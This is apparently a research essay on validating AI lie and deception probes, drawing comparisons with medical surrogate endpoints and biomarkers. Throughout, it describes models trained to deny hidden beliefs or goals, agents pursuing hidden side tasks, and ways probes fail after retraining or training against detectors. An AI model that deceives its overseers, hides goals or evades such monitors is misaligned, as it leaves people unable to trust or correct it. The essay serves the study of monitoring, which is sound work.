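Interpretability research has recently produced its own candidate biomarker for Alzheimer's disease, the length of DNA fragments in blood. The biotechnology company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, an AI model that reads these fragments and the chemical tags attached to them, and used it to detect the disease. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the two companies decomposed the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder and found that nine features were responsible for most of the detector's performance. All nine strongly correlated with fragment length. This was a surprise, because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to the chemical tags, not to fragment length.

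The researchers then built a much simpler classifier from measurements of fragment length alone. They trained it on 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's, and tested it on 25 people from a separate study, who differed from the first group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. For comparison, they built classifiers the same way from markers that other researchers had proposed.

| Measurements used | AUROC in the separate group | 95% confidence interval |
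|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Chemical tags | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length worked at least somewhat in new patients, since its interval excludes 0.5. But with only 25 people, the intervals overlap a lot, so the test can't show that fragment length is better than the older markers.

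Goodfire also notes that the analysis explains the AI model, not the disease. Fragment length might reflect damage from Alzheimer's, or it might correlate with something about the patients or how the samples were collected. The simple classifier scored only 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, which Goodfire takes as a sign that the marker may be specific to Alzheimer's. But the classifier could also have scored this low because the marker depended on a quirk of the Alzheimer's samples that the Parkinson's samples lacked. The companies are now testing the marker in larger groups.

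## How far does the comparison with medicine hold for AI monitors?

Running a fixed lie probe over new conversations is much like using one hospital's sepsis alarm in another hospital. Citing lower probe scores as evidence that retraining made a model more honest is more like running a drug trial that counts extra heartbeats instead of deaths. In this second case, in Prentice's notation, Z is the training change (0 for the old model, 1 for the retrained one), S is the probe's score, and T is whether a response is a lie.

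Medical researchers have also begun to judge treatments by the scores of AI models. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, discuss models that predict heart failure from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. If researchers train such a model on untreated patients and then judge a new drug by how much it lowers the predicted risk, the model may mislead them even if it predicts heart failure very well. The change in predicted risk is a reliable guide only if the drug acts through something that shows up on an ECG and the training data included examples of it. Researchers can't check this without outcomes from treated patients, so they have to rely on knowledge of how the drug works. A lie probe raises the same problem after the model it monitors is retrained,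 because the probe's developers fitted and tested it on the model as it was before retraining.

### When a probe's scores fall

Suppose a developer puts 10,000 test questions to a model before and after retraining it for honesty. Before, the model lies 2,000 times, and the probe flags 80% of the lies and 1% of the honest answers. Afterwards, the number of flags falls from 1,680 to 495. Two explanations fit this equally well (the numbers are invented):

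| | Before retraining | After, if the model lies less | After, if its representation moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 2,000 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Lies flagged | 1,600 | 400 | 415 |
| Honest answers flagged | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| All flags | 1,680 | 495 | 495 |
| Share of unflagged answers that are lies | 4.8% | 1.1% | 16.7% |

In the last column, retraining changed how the model represents its lies but not how often it lies, so the probe now catches only 21% of them.

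The relevant condition is Prentice's fourth, which requires that answers with the same score be equally likely to be lies, whichever model wrote them. In the last column, an unflagged answer is more than three times as likely to be a lie as before, so the condition fails and the score badly misleads the developer. The condition also fails when the model really does lie less, since the chance that an unflagged answer is a lie then drops from 4.8% to 1.1%. Lying affects the score and not the other way round, so when lies become rarer, an answer with a given score is less likely to be a lie. This second failure is harmless because flagged and unflagged answers are both less likely to be lies than before, which satisfies the weaker condition described earlier, that a treatment may have extra benefits but no extra harms.

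The developer can therefore ask for something more useful than the fourth condition, namely that retraining leaves the catch rate and the false-alarm rate unchanged:

P(S | T, Z) = P(S | T)

If the detector still flags 80% of lies and 1% of other responses, the number of lies L can be calculated from the number of flags. With 495 flags in 10,000 responses, 0.8L + 0.01(10,000 − L) = 495, so L = 500. If the model's representation has changed, the same calculation still gives 500, although the model has lied 2,000 times.

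Probes often become less accurate after retraining. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes to two small models to detect properties of the prompt, such as harmful intent or personal information, then altered the models in up to 12 ways and applied the old probes without refitting them. Retraining a model can't change whether a prompt contains someone's address, so any loss of accuracy had to come from the probe no longer fitting the model. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Compressing a model by storing its weights less precisely did so in at most about 3% of cases. New probes fitted to a sample of the altered models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the information the probes needed was usually still in the model.

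### Telling the two explanations apart

The developer in the example could make several checks:

| Check | If the model lies less | If its representation moved |
|---|---|---|
| Have the retrained model read the old model's lies, and score its activations | Scores stay high | Scores fall |
| Map the new activations back onto the old ones, then apply the old probe | About 495 flags | Flags rise towards 1,680 |
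| Fit a new probe to the retrained model | Few flags | Many flags |
| Label 200 random unflagged answers | About 2 lies | About 33 lies |

Rescoring the old lies holds the text fixed, so any difference in scores must come from the models. Al Zami and colleagues used a similar control when they had an original model read a fine-tuned model's transcripts. But the retrained model may represent reading an old lie differently from telling a new one.

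Mapping the activations back requires no labels. The developer runs the same ordinary prompts through both models and fits a simple map from the new activations to the old. In Duan's experiments this repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though a repair counted if it recovered only half of the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes on models still in training fell almost to chance accuracy within 1,500 further steps, and that such a map restored them in all nine cases tested. However, Duan didn't test lie probes, and a map fitted to ordinary text could miss a change that affects only lies.

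To fit a new probe, the developer needs labelled lies from the retrained model and will usually get them by instructing it to lie. A probe fitted this way may miss lies the model tells without being told to.

Of these checks, only labelling a random sample measures lying itself. It serves the same purpose as Schultzberg's random audits, but it works only if the labeller can tell whether an answer is a lie.

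### Experiments that doctors can't run

AI developers have a large advantage over medical researchers because they can see what would have happened without the treatment. No drug trial can show this for an individual patient. A developer who keeps the old model can put each question to both versions and compare the answers and scores. Models' answers are partly random, so the developer has to ask each question several times or hold the random choices fixed. Dean and colleagues can only forecast the untreated outcome from each patient's earlier ECG, which requires further assumptions.

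Developers can also run many more trials than medical researchers can. The analysis of tumour disappearance in breast cancer covered 12 trials, each lasting years. Duan made 2,520 comparisons, although they came from only 21 altered models and are far from independent. In principle, a developer could retrain a small model in 50 different ways and check whether the change in probe scores predicts the change in lying. Doing this with the largest models would be expensive, and results from small models might not apply to them.

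Finally, other researchers can repeat an experiment exactly. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reran the published experiment behind the standard recipe for deception probes and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe's catch rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from at least 96% to 73%.

### A true endpoint that is hard to label

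Medical labels can be disputed too, as the sepsis alarm showed, but researchers who distrust a label can often count deaths instead, and researchers studying deception have no equivalent measure. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a system tries to make someone believe something false in order to achieve some outcome.

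Deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then play in the garden. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who obviously doesn't believe it, habit is more likely. Researchers can run similar tests on a language model by changing the prompt to alter the model's beliefs about the user, then checking whether the deception changes too. These tests take little effort to run, but the results need careful interpretation because a new prompt can change more than the one belief.

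Role-play is another difficulty, because a model that treats a scene as fiction may not intend to deceive anyone. In one benchmark prompt, the model is a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as if writing a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written prompts from this benchmark, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

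Prompts can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it continued to say so under most questioning. They think the prompt probably changed its belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake. Replacing "deception" with "lying" doesn't avoid the difficulty, since the definition of a lie also depends on what the model believes.

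The effect on real datasets can be large. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples by asking models questions neutrally and then under pressure. GPT-5 reviewed the labels with full information about each case and changed about 25% of them overall, and 46% in a setting that tested whether models favour text presented as their own. Some of the supposed lies were probably random changes in the models' answers. Hopkins and colleagues then fine-tuned models to say whether they had lied, which raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training but only to 0.70–0.75 on other kinds. Bad labels may account for some of this gap, because a detector can fit them by learning to recognise the setting.

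Labels may also be wrong more often for one model than for the other, as with the biased judge described earlier. Schultzberg suggests having people label samples from both models to estimate this bias, though people would find it just as hard to decide what the model believes.

Researchers can try to get around the problem by training a model to lie about something specific. But as Cooney and colleagues point out, a model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may have come to believe the claim, or learned to repeat the sentence by reflex. They surveyed seven families of models trained to lie and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were trained to deny. If a detector fails to flag such a model, the reason may be that the model isn't lying.

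Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning mentions a hidden belief that their answers deny. Some, for example, believe that the user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. To check that the belief extended beyond the training examples, the researchers gave the models tasks such as French translations in which word endings depend on the speaker's gender. Models based on the newer of two Qwen versions acted on the belief in 78% of these tests, and those based on the older one did so in 60%.

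Detectors did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. The standard probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing. Part of this drop came from the choice of threshold, since the probe's AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. A probe that reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The researchers had refitted the detectors to each trained model, so outdated probes can't explain the results.

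They also prompted models without the special training to keep the secret about gender. The standard probe did badly there too, so it was probably unsuited to this kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on these models, which suggests that the special training had weakened it. This should worry the developer with falling scores, because a new probe can be accurate on the lies a retrained model tells on request and still miss many of the lies the model has learned to tell.

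A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but its task was easier because the researchers had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the belief. They acknowledge that building such test cases is circular, because proving that a model holds a belief it denies is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build test cases only from lies that someone can already detect.

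### Paying for understanding later

Boxo, first author of *Caught in the Act*, argues more broadly in the forum post *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* that developers can build a deception probe without understanding the model, but need that understanding to validate the probe. To label the test cases, they may have to know what is happening inside the model. If the test lies come from prompts that ask for deception, the probe may detect the effects of those prompts rather than deception itself. If the lies come from models trained to lie, the developer needs evidence that these models lie for the intended reason. The developer also needs to know what scores the probe gives harmless models, which may vary with how each model was trained.

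A commenter replied that mechanistic research also has to produce behavioural evidence, and is unlikely to do this better than simpler methods do. Current explanations leave out a lot, and people are more easily convinced by what a model does. Boxo partly agrees and thinks that extensive behavioural testing may be enough.

Medicine supports Boxo's argument in one respect, because researchers can validate a surrogate without knowing why it works if they have enough trials that count deaths or heart attacks. An AI developer can do the same when the text alone is enough to label an example, as it usually is for a request for help with a cyberattack, and Boxo considers probes highly reasonable for tasks like this. Hidden intentions have no equivalent of a death count, so labelled examples are harder to get. Developers would still need such examples for a mechanistic detector, to test the mechanism.

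### Will the mechanism survive the next model?

Human arteries work the same way they did when the first LDL trials began, so old trials still help predict what new drugs will do. AI developers replace their models every few months and may also change the architecture, so a mechanism found in one model could be missing from the next. A system can also change while the model's weights stay the same. For example, if an AI agent starts keeping its plans in a notes file, a probe that looks for planning in the model's activations may find much less of it.

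There may also be no single mechanism to find. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens another's line of attack. The program may have no component that represents discovered attacks, because each one can result from its general search for good moves. The researchers doubt that language models work exactly this way, but a model's lies could similarly have little in common internally.

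These objections apply at least as strongly to correlational probes, which also depend on the activations staying similar. Some structure does survive further training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits, taken from an early stage of a 7-billion-parameter model's training, could still steer the finished chat model. But the truth and refusal directions described earlier differed in how well they survived post-training, so developers can't assume that any particular direction will last. Results can differ even for similar probes. Duan's refusal probes mostly kept working after fine-tuning, whereas *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that refusal training clearly weakened standard probes on the same collection of prompts.

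A better reply is that developers don't have to assume the structure is fixed, because they can check it after every update. With Steel's method, they would only need to check the stages of the mechanism where a difference is likely. Duan could also predict fairly well which probes an unfamiliar kind of update would damage, so developers could check those first. For an unfamiliar model, the predictions were hardly better than a table of averages, though there were only two models to learn from. This reply applies only to ordinary retraining. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that training a model against a detector can break the detector's link with the behaviour.

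A new architecture is harder to deal with. Duan's repair matches each layer of the old model with the same layer of the new one, which is impossible if the layers don't correspond. Developers would have to locate the mechanism again and rely on monitors that read text until they found it. The agent's notes file is an easier problem, since a monitor can read that too.

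## When should a mechanistic explanation raise confidence in a monitor?

An explanation of how a detector works is evidence that it will generalise to new data only if researchers can find such explanations more often for detectors that generalise than for those that don't. If they can explain almost any detector, an explanation is very weak evidence that a detector will generalise.

Suppose that 40 of 100 detectors with high training scores would still work after a particular shift in the data. Suppose also that researchers can think of a plausible explanation for 36 of those 40 (90%) and for 45 of the other 60 (75%). Learning that a detector has a plausible explanation then raises the chance that it would still work from 40% to 36/81, or about 44%.

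Suppose the researchers then use each explanation to predict a result on new data before they run the test, and the prediction is correct for 80% of the good detectors and 20% of the bad ones. About 29 good detectors and 9 bad ones pass, so passing raises the chance that a detector is good from 44% to about 76%.

In general, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two rates:

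odds after = odds before × P(evidence | good) / P(evidence | bad)

The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.75 = 1.2 for the plausible explanation and 0.80/0.20 = 4 for the successful prediction. Multiplying the starting odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67, by both ratios gives final odds of 3.2.

The prediction provides this much evidence only because the researchers commit to it before they see the result. If they could revise the explanation after each failure and make five independent attempts, 67% of the bad detectors would pass at least once, and a pass would raise the probability that a detector is good only from 44% to 54%. An easy prediction also provides little evidence. The developer chose all 100 detectors for their high training scores, so nearly all of them, good or bad, would score well on more examples from the same datasets.

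### Explanations for random networks

The 75% figure is made up, but there is good evidence that explanations are easy to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis, which tested a great many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

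The paper applies the same idea to language models by analysing untrained networks. In one experiment, the researchers fitted probes to each layer of BERT, an older language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probes did much better than chance at every layer. But when the researchers repeated the analysis on 20 copies of BERT with random weights, no layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. A random network still gives each word its own pattern of activations, so a probe can presumably learn that "awful" appears in bad reviews without using anything BERT has learned.

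Two other experiments had more encouraging results. Probes identifying parts of speech did better on the middle layers of the trained model than on the random copies, though this margin was much smaller than their margin over a simple baseline. Probes predicting a place's location from its name did better on the last layers of a trained model (Pythia-160M) than on copies in which only the word vectors were intact.

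The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis on a set of randomised networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

To meet the usual 5% standard, a layer of the trained network had to beat all 20 random networks, which gives a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048. If one random network matches it, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095. The film-review result doesn't show that training added nothing, and the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers.

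Other methods share this problem with probes. The paper cites studies in which SAEs found apparently interpretable features in random networks, and others in which methods based on swapping activations found algorithms in random networks. The second result can happen when the search for the algorithm's variables is flexible enough.

A developer could test a lie probe in this way by running the same transcripts through a randomised copy of the model. If a probe fitted to the copy detects the lies equally well, the words in the transcripts are enough to explain the result, without any account of how the model represents deception. Passing this test shows only that training put something relevant into the activations. The researchers may still have described it incorrectly, since several incompatible descriptions may fit equally well. The paper recommends that researchers report all the explanations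 that fit instead of picking one.

### Five questions about an explanation

Leavitt (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, had already argued that researchers in the field relied too heavily on intuition. His advice was to use intuition as a starting point for hypotheses that a test could prove false. For a monitor, that advice leads to five questions:

1. If the explanation is right, which changes in the data would make the detector fail?
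2. Does the planned use avoid those changes?
3. Did anyone use the explanation to predict a result on new data before the test?
4. Does removing the signal remove the behaviour?
5. Could the model produce the behaviour by another route?

This order saves work because a developer can think through the likely failures and compare them with the planned use before running any experiment. If no change in the data would count against the explanation, the developer has nothing to test.

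von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, show how an explanation can predict failures. They had models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and counted a false answer as a lie if the model's default assistant believed otherwise. Most existing probes seemed to work. But the false answers came with the character's prompt and the true ones with an ordinary prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. When the researchers put both kinds of answer after the character's prompt, the AUROC of a probe built by the standard recipe fell from 0.862 to 0.438 on Llama-3.3-70B.

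One of the researchers' explanations was that the probes detected whether an answer followed instructions, which usually goes with honesty in the training data. If so, the probes should score a false answer that follows instructions higher than a true one that doesn't. The researchers asked questions such as "What is 7 + 6?", told the model to answer in square brackets, and compared "(13)" with "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes scored the wrong answers as more truthful, with AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39. The exception scored 0 on another of the team's tests.

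This explanation is convincing because it could easily have been wrong. But it explains what the probes had learned from their data, and little about how the model produces a lie.

### Removing the signal

Researchers often check a direction by steering along it, but a large enough push can change a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. A proposed additional check is "silencing", which means ablating the direction and measuring whether the behaviour becomes rarer. For a direction v of length 1, the ablation is

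h ← h − (h·v)v

Researchers can test a probe by silencing the direction it reads, which means removing the part of the model's activation that lies along that direction. For example, silencing the direction (1, 0) in the activation (3, 1) leaves (0, 1). If the model then stops lying, and silencing random directions has no such effect, the probe probably reads something the model uses to lie. The researchers also have to check that the model still works normally on other prompts, since a broken model may stop lying too.

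A negative result is much harder to interpret. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) removed probe directions from small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string has contained an odd or even number of 1s, then fitted new probes to what was left. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's, so the information was still there.

Jiang explains this with a network that stores a value y twice, as (y, y). A probe reads the first copy, and silencing that copy leaves (0, y). If the rest of the network also reads the first copy, its performance collapses even though y survives in the second. If the rest of the network reads the second copy, its performance doesn't change, although it depends on y just as much. A collapse is still useful evidence for a monitor because it shows that the probe and the network rely on the same copy. If silencing has no effect,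 the network may still depend on y.

His alternative is to remove a direction, fit a new probe, remove that probe's direction too, and repeat until no linear probe beats guessing. He then deletes all these directions from the running network and compares the lost accuracy with the loss from deleting the same number of random directions. On the odd-or-even task and a similar one, deleting one direction had eliminated at most 4.9% of the networks' accuracy above chance. Deleting the whole set eliminated 78% to 98% of it in nine of ten combinations of task and network, compared with less than 4% for random directions.

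This test has limits of its own:

- On a task that involved counting nested brackets, new probes still worked after Jiang had removed 100 of the 128 possible directions. Removing 100 random directions cost between 31% and 64% of accuracy, so the damage was partly due to the number removed.
- In one run on the odd-or-even task, no linear probe could read the answer any more, yet the network still solved the task. It may have used the information in a form that linear probes can't read.
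- In larger pretrained networks, only 4 of 16 runs reached the point where probes did no better than guessing. Even these networks had at most 160 million parameters, and Jiang did not study lying.

A good detector can also fail the silencing check because it reads a signal the model doesn't use. The check tests only whether the signal helps cause the behaviour. If the explanation is that the behaviour causes the signal, the developer should test whether it still does in the new setting.

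### Applying the questions to a lie probe

The rationale for the knowledge direction that Al Zami and colleagues built is unusually clear. A model can only falsely deny knowing something if it does know it, so the detector should work on such denials but not on lies in general. The results fit this prediction. In the outside lie-detection competition, the direction had an AUROC of only 0.239 on a model trained to make up citations. A model that invents a source presumably doesn't know of a real one, so a detector of knowledge would be expected to rank these lies below honest answers. A developer who used the direction as a general lie detector would be going beyond its intended use, which is to detect false denials.

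Before any evaluation, Al Zami and colleagues predicted which end of the direction would indicate a lie, and they chose the layers for three further models before seeing those results. In tests that kept the wording fixed and used random directions for comparison, the predictions came true on Llama and Mistral, narrowly on Qwen, and not on Gemma.

These successes would be stronger evidence if a direction that tracked only the question's topic would have failed the same tests. On the models trained to conceal a user's gender, the knowledge direction passed on Llama and failed on Mistral. Even on Llama, a version built without the benchmark's question template scored 0.747, no better than the best random directions.

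The researchers also built a second direction from new questions and set 11 criteria for it beforehand. It met all 11, but this adds little evidence for the explanation. The new direction was almost identical to the old one, with a cosine of 0.99, and the researchers tested it on the same replies, so it would probably have passed whether or not the explanation was right.

The causal evidence is thin. The researchers describe two small steering experiments with this direction as no more than suggestive. Silencing the direction would also be hard to interpret. If that removed the model's knowledge, the model could still say "I do not know", but the statement would now be true. Researchers would have to ask the model the question directly to check whether it could still answer.

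A model may also store its knowledge in a form the direction misses. The explanation therefore justifies somewhat more confidence in the direction as a detector of false denials on Llama, a smaller increase on Mistral, and hardly any on an untested model. The direction would still be a weak monitor. With the threshold set to flag 1% of the honest answers in each of Llama's five datasets, it caught 21% of lies, while a standard probe caught 32%.

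### Applying them to a detector of wrong answers

The explanation behind Huang and colleagues' price detector is much more complete, because it covers the model's whole algorithm for comparing a price with two bounds. The detector should therefore keep working after changes that don't affect this algorithm, such as typos or a new currency sign. It should fail if the task changes, for example if the price and the bounds are in different currencies and the model has to convert them first. A developer can easily tell which kind of change the planned use involves.

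The explanation could also have changed a developer's choice of detector. On ordinary prompts, counterfactual simulation had an AUROC of 0.907 and an ordinary probe on the last token had 0.955, so a developer going by these scores would have chosen the probe. With a new currency sign, simulation scored 0.856 and the probe 0.627. Huang and colleagues took the algorithm from earlier research, so they couldn't have tailored it to the new prompts, though they did choose which shifts to test.

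Swapping activations is a more demanding test of a mechanistic explanation than silencing them, because the proposed algorithm has to predict which answer the model will give after the swap. Silencing only shows that performance gets worse. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that high swap accuracy for one algorithm doesn't rule out a different one that fits equally well.

The main weakness is that the model could reach the right answer by an unfamiliar method, which simulation would wrongly treat as a sign of error. The model could also go wrong at a step the explanation leaves out, and the explanation leaves out most of the steps for the multiple-choice exam. The case for BRAF inhibitors in colorectal cancer failed because of a similar omission. Huang and colleagues' explanation should raise confidence in the monitor a lot when the model compares prices in a new currency,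 and very little when it answers exam questions.

### When broader training data is the better purchase

A developer with a limited budget could spend it on more varied examples instead of on understanding the model. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) made the best case so far for this in *Telling FIBS*. They assembled 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, including ordinary chats, deception games and misreported tool results. Nearly all the lies contradict a well-known fact or something earlier in the transcript, so the researchers could label the transcripts without knowing what a particular model believed, and reuse them for many models.

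They then tested the probes on AI agents instructed to pursue a hidden task alongside the user's. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". On one set of tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The difference was larger at a 1% false-alarm rate, where one probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open model. Performance was still improving when the researchers ran out of training data.

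The probes also worked on some lies that no reader could detect from the text. In one test, two models both denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one had it. A probe told the two sets of denials apart with an AUROC of 0.995. Across eight models with hidden goals, however, the probe's median AUROC was 0.908, no better than the 0.913 from measuring how strongly each model leaned towards admitting that it had been untruthful.

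In Al Zami and colleagues' tests on Llama, the standard probe averaged 0.778 over five datasets and the knowledge direction averaged 0.825. Training the probe instead on 3,285 of Llama's own answers, labelled as lies or honest, raised its average to about 0.88. A developer who can get a few thousand reliable labels of this kind should probably train a probe on them first.

More data doesn't help if all of it contains the same misleading correlation. Von Klinski and colleagues tested a probe trained on 129,776 responses, more than any of the others, and it scored 0.032 on the square-bracket questions. They trained their own probe on simple facts about three topics, but added questions where the instructions demanded a false answer, so that following instructions no longer correlated with telling the truth. It scored 1.000 on the bracket questions, as expected, because its training data was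 designed for this purpose. Its score of 0.976 on the role-play answers that shared a prompt, compared with 0.901 for the best earlier probe, is better evidence.

Here, the researchers learned which data to add from an explanation of the probes' failures. Developers without such an explanation can still test whether variety helps by leaving out one dataset at a time, but they can't be sure they have found every misleading correlation. On Gemma 4, an earlier probe that uses the question "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three tests that von Klinski and colleagues had designed around suspected shortcuts, but scored 0.171 on the role-play answers.

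Broader data helps more than understanding the mechanism when developers can label examples reliably and collect some that resemble the planned use. Understanding the mechanism helps more when they can't get such labels, or when two detectors do equally well on all the available data but would behave differently in deployment.

A mechanistic explanation can also help a developer decide which conditions to test. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to promote a fictional cloud provider, but only when the prompt said that the user was an enterprise customer. The probe caught 94% of the model's denials of this goal to enterprise customers, at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 2% of the same denials to users of the free version. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free users. A developer who tested only the free version would probably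 conclude that the model had no hidden goal, unless they knew what triggered it.
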